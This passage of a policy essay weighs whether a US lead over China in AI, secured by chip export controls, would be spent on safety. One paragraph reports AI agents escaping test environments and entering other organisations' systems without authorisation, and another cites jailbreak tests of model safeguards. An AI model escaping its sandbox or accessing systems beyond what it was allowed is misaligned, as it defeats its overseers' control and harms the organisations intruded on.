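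Critics argue that controls push China to develop substitutes. According to *If superintelligence isn't imminent*, an earlier Brookings commentary discussed below, the Chinese model GLM-5 relies entirely on domestic chips and codes about as well as its American competitors. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. Anthropic answers that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls, and that Chinese factories still cannot get the most advanced lithography machines or make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities. Both sides have a point, since China can train good models on its own chips but cannot yet make nearly enough of them. The controls are therefore more likely to preserve a lead for a few years than permanently.

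Parrack thinks the advantage in compute matters more than the few months' lead in models. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. A laboratory working at that speed could stop for about 47 percent of each year and still keep up with its rival. It would gain time for caution every year, instead of using up a fixed lead of a few months.

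The estimate is uncertain, and if American research were that much faster, the gap should be growing. Chinese developers may stay close because copying a discovery takes less work than making it. But if they depend on copying, an American slowdown would slow them too, so the United States could be more cautious without losing as much of its lead.

### Whether the leaders are more careful

In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, all developers have the same preferences, and the leader can take more safety precautions and still win because it is ahead. A Chinese lead would therefore make the world as safe as an American lead of the same size. Arguing for an American lead in particular requires evidence about how American and Chinese developers behave.

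Anthropic offers some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful about safety. In 2025, only three of 13 top Chinese developers published any safety evaluations, and none disclosed evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When CAISI, the US government's testing centre, used a common jailbreak to send overtly malicious requests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese developers also often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone who downloads them remove the safeguards.

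These figures show how well companies prevent other people from misusing their models, but American companies have a poor record of controlling the models themselves. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Parrack reports that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misconduct by its agents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta has also disclosed a testing incident.

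Leading companies may have more such incidents because they have the most capable agents, and they deserve some credit for disclosing them. According to an article in Lawfare, Chinese rules require developers to document where their training data came from and pass benchmarks covering 31 listed risks, though these concern content more than loss of control. The evidence therefore supports the second premise for misuse, but is much less convincing for loss of control, the danger that most needs extra time to solve.

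### What the lead pays for

American officials mostly describe the lead as something to extend. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by declaring a race for "global dominance", and the first of its three pillars is faster innovation. It also recommends research on understanding and controlling AI systems, but not slower development. The Biden administration's controls also rested partly on the belief that the first country to reach human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Chatham House says the present controls are meant to slow China so that the United States has more time "to advance domestic AI capabilities". If Washington uses the time that way, the third premise is false.

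The approved H200 sales are also hard to reconcile with the argument, because a government that needed its lead to keep the world safe would not sell part of it for a share of the revenue. Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser when the controls began, said of the sales, "We are literally handing away our advantage."

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI gave up a product that competitors could have matched, which is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes accept a delay for safety. But no law required the decision, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company that holds back a release can also still use the model internally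 or train its successor.

OpenAI's closest competitors are also American. In the race model, a leader's caution depends on the gap between first and second place. If Anthropic or Google is a few weeks behind OpenAI, keeping chips from China does not widen that gap. A national lead gives American companies time for safety work only if they agree to slow down together or their government makes them.

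President Trump could have asked for that on 29 September, when six companies signed his White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. These measures could catch a dangerous model, but none limits how fast a company develops the next one. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

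### How near superintelligence is

The value of a lead also depends on how soon superintelligence might arrive. Sullivan and his co-author Tal Feldman asked in *Foreign Affairs* whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or plateau. If it accelerates, they argue, Washington should tighten the controls as far as it can enforce them. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) took up their question and argued that progress had plateaued, so strict controls would mainly make American companies lose their largest foreign market and let Chinese chips replace theirs.

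The claim about a plateau is out of date. In April, Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model, which finds software vulnerabilities without human help. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI.

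Faster AI progress strengthens the case for chip controls because it gives China less time to build substitutes before AI becomes dangerous. But a government seeking dominance would also value its lead most when superintelligence was near, so faster progress doesn't show that the controls serve safety. Brookings describes the original hope for the controls as reaching superintelligence first and gaining a "permanent and decisive" economic, technological and military advantage.

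Faster progress also makes it more urgent to start using the lead to slow down for safety work. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He thinks they can learn more from today's models, and that "even an extra year or two" of safety work before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A lead of a few months would cover only a fraction of that time. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would cover it, but only if American developers used nearly all of it for safety work.

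The fourth premise, that such work would succeed, is the hardest to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If researchers don't know how to make superintelligence safe, a year of delay may leave them with better tests but no solution.

### Committing the lead in advance

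A government that means to spend its lead on caution will have to slow its own developers at some point. The argument therefore postpones the first test but doesn't escape it. An analyst can ask now whether the state has committed itself to that slowdown. The timing of the promise matters because giving up a lead gets harder as a valuable new model comes closer. A useful commitment would have:

- a trigger that outsiders can check, such as a model passing a test of dangerous capabilities;
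- a stated amount of time or computing power that developers must then devote to safety;
- the same duty for every leading domestic developer, so that none gains by refusing; and
- a public procedure for cancelling it, so that officials can't drop it quietly.

Amodei has proposed something close to this. In his September essay, he asks companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, then asks democracies to coordinate limits on the pace of AI, and finally seeks an agreement with China and other authoritarian governments. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reports that major developers backed his call to slow down, but policymakers' reactions were mixed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law that would include speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.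 Amodei still wants to keep the export controls and rejects a complete pause.

Anthropic has acted on the first step by beginning to work with outside evaluators. A law containing the speed limits would provide much of what the lead argument now lacks. But a company can't make commitments for a government, and the American government doesn't pass the check, because its review of new models is voluntary and the accord only suggests that laws might eventually make sense.

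A commitment to slow down at home also gives China no reason to do the same. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. To use its lead to negotiate a mutual slowdown, Washington would have to say what China would gain by agreeing, including when the controls would end.

One reasonable objection is that a rival could use a published commitment to time its push to catch up. A state could reduce that danger by tying the length of the delay to the size of its lead. For example, Congress could require American developers to devote half of any lead over the best Chinese model to safety work, so a three-month lead would mean a delay of about six weeks. The required delay would shrink if Chinese developers narrowed the gap. Someone outside the Commerce Department would have to measure the lead,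 because officials who wanted to avoid a delay could understate it.
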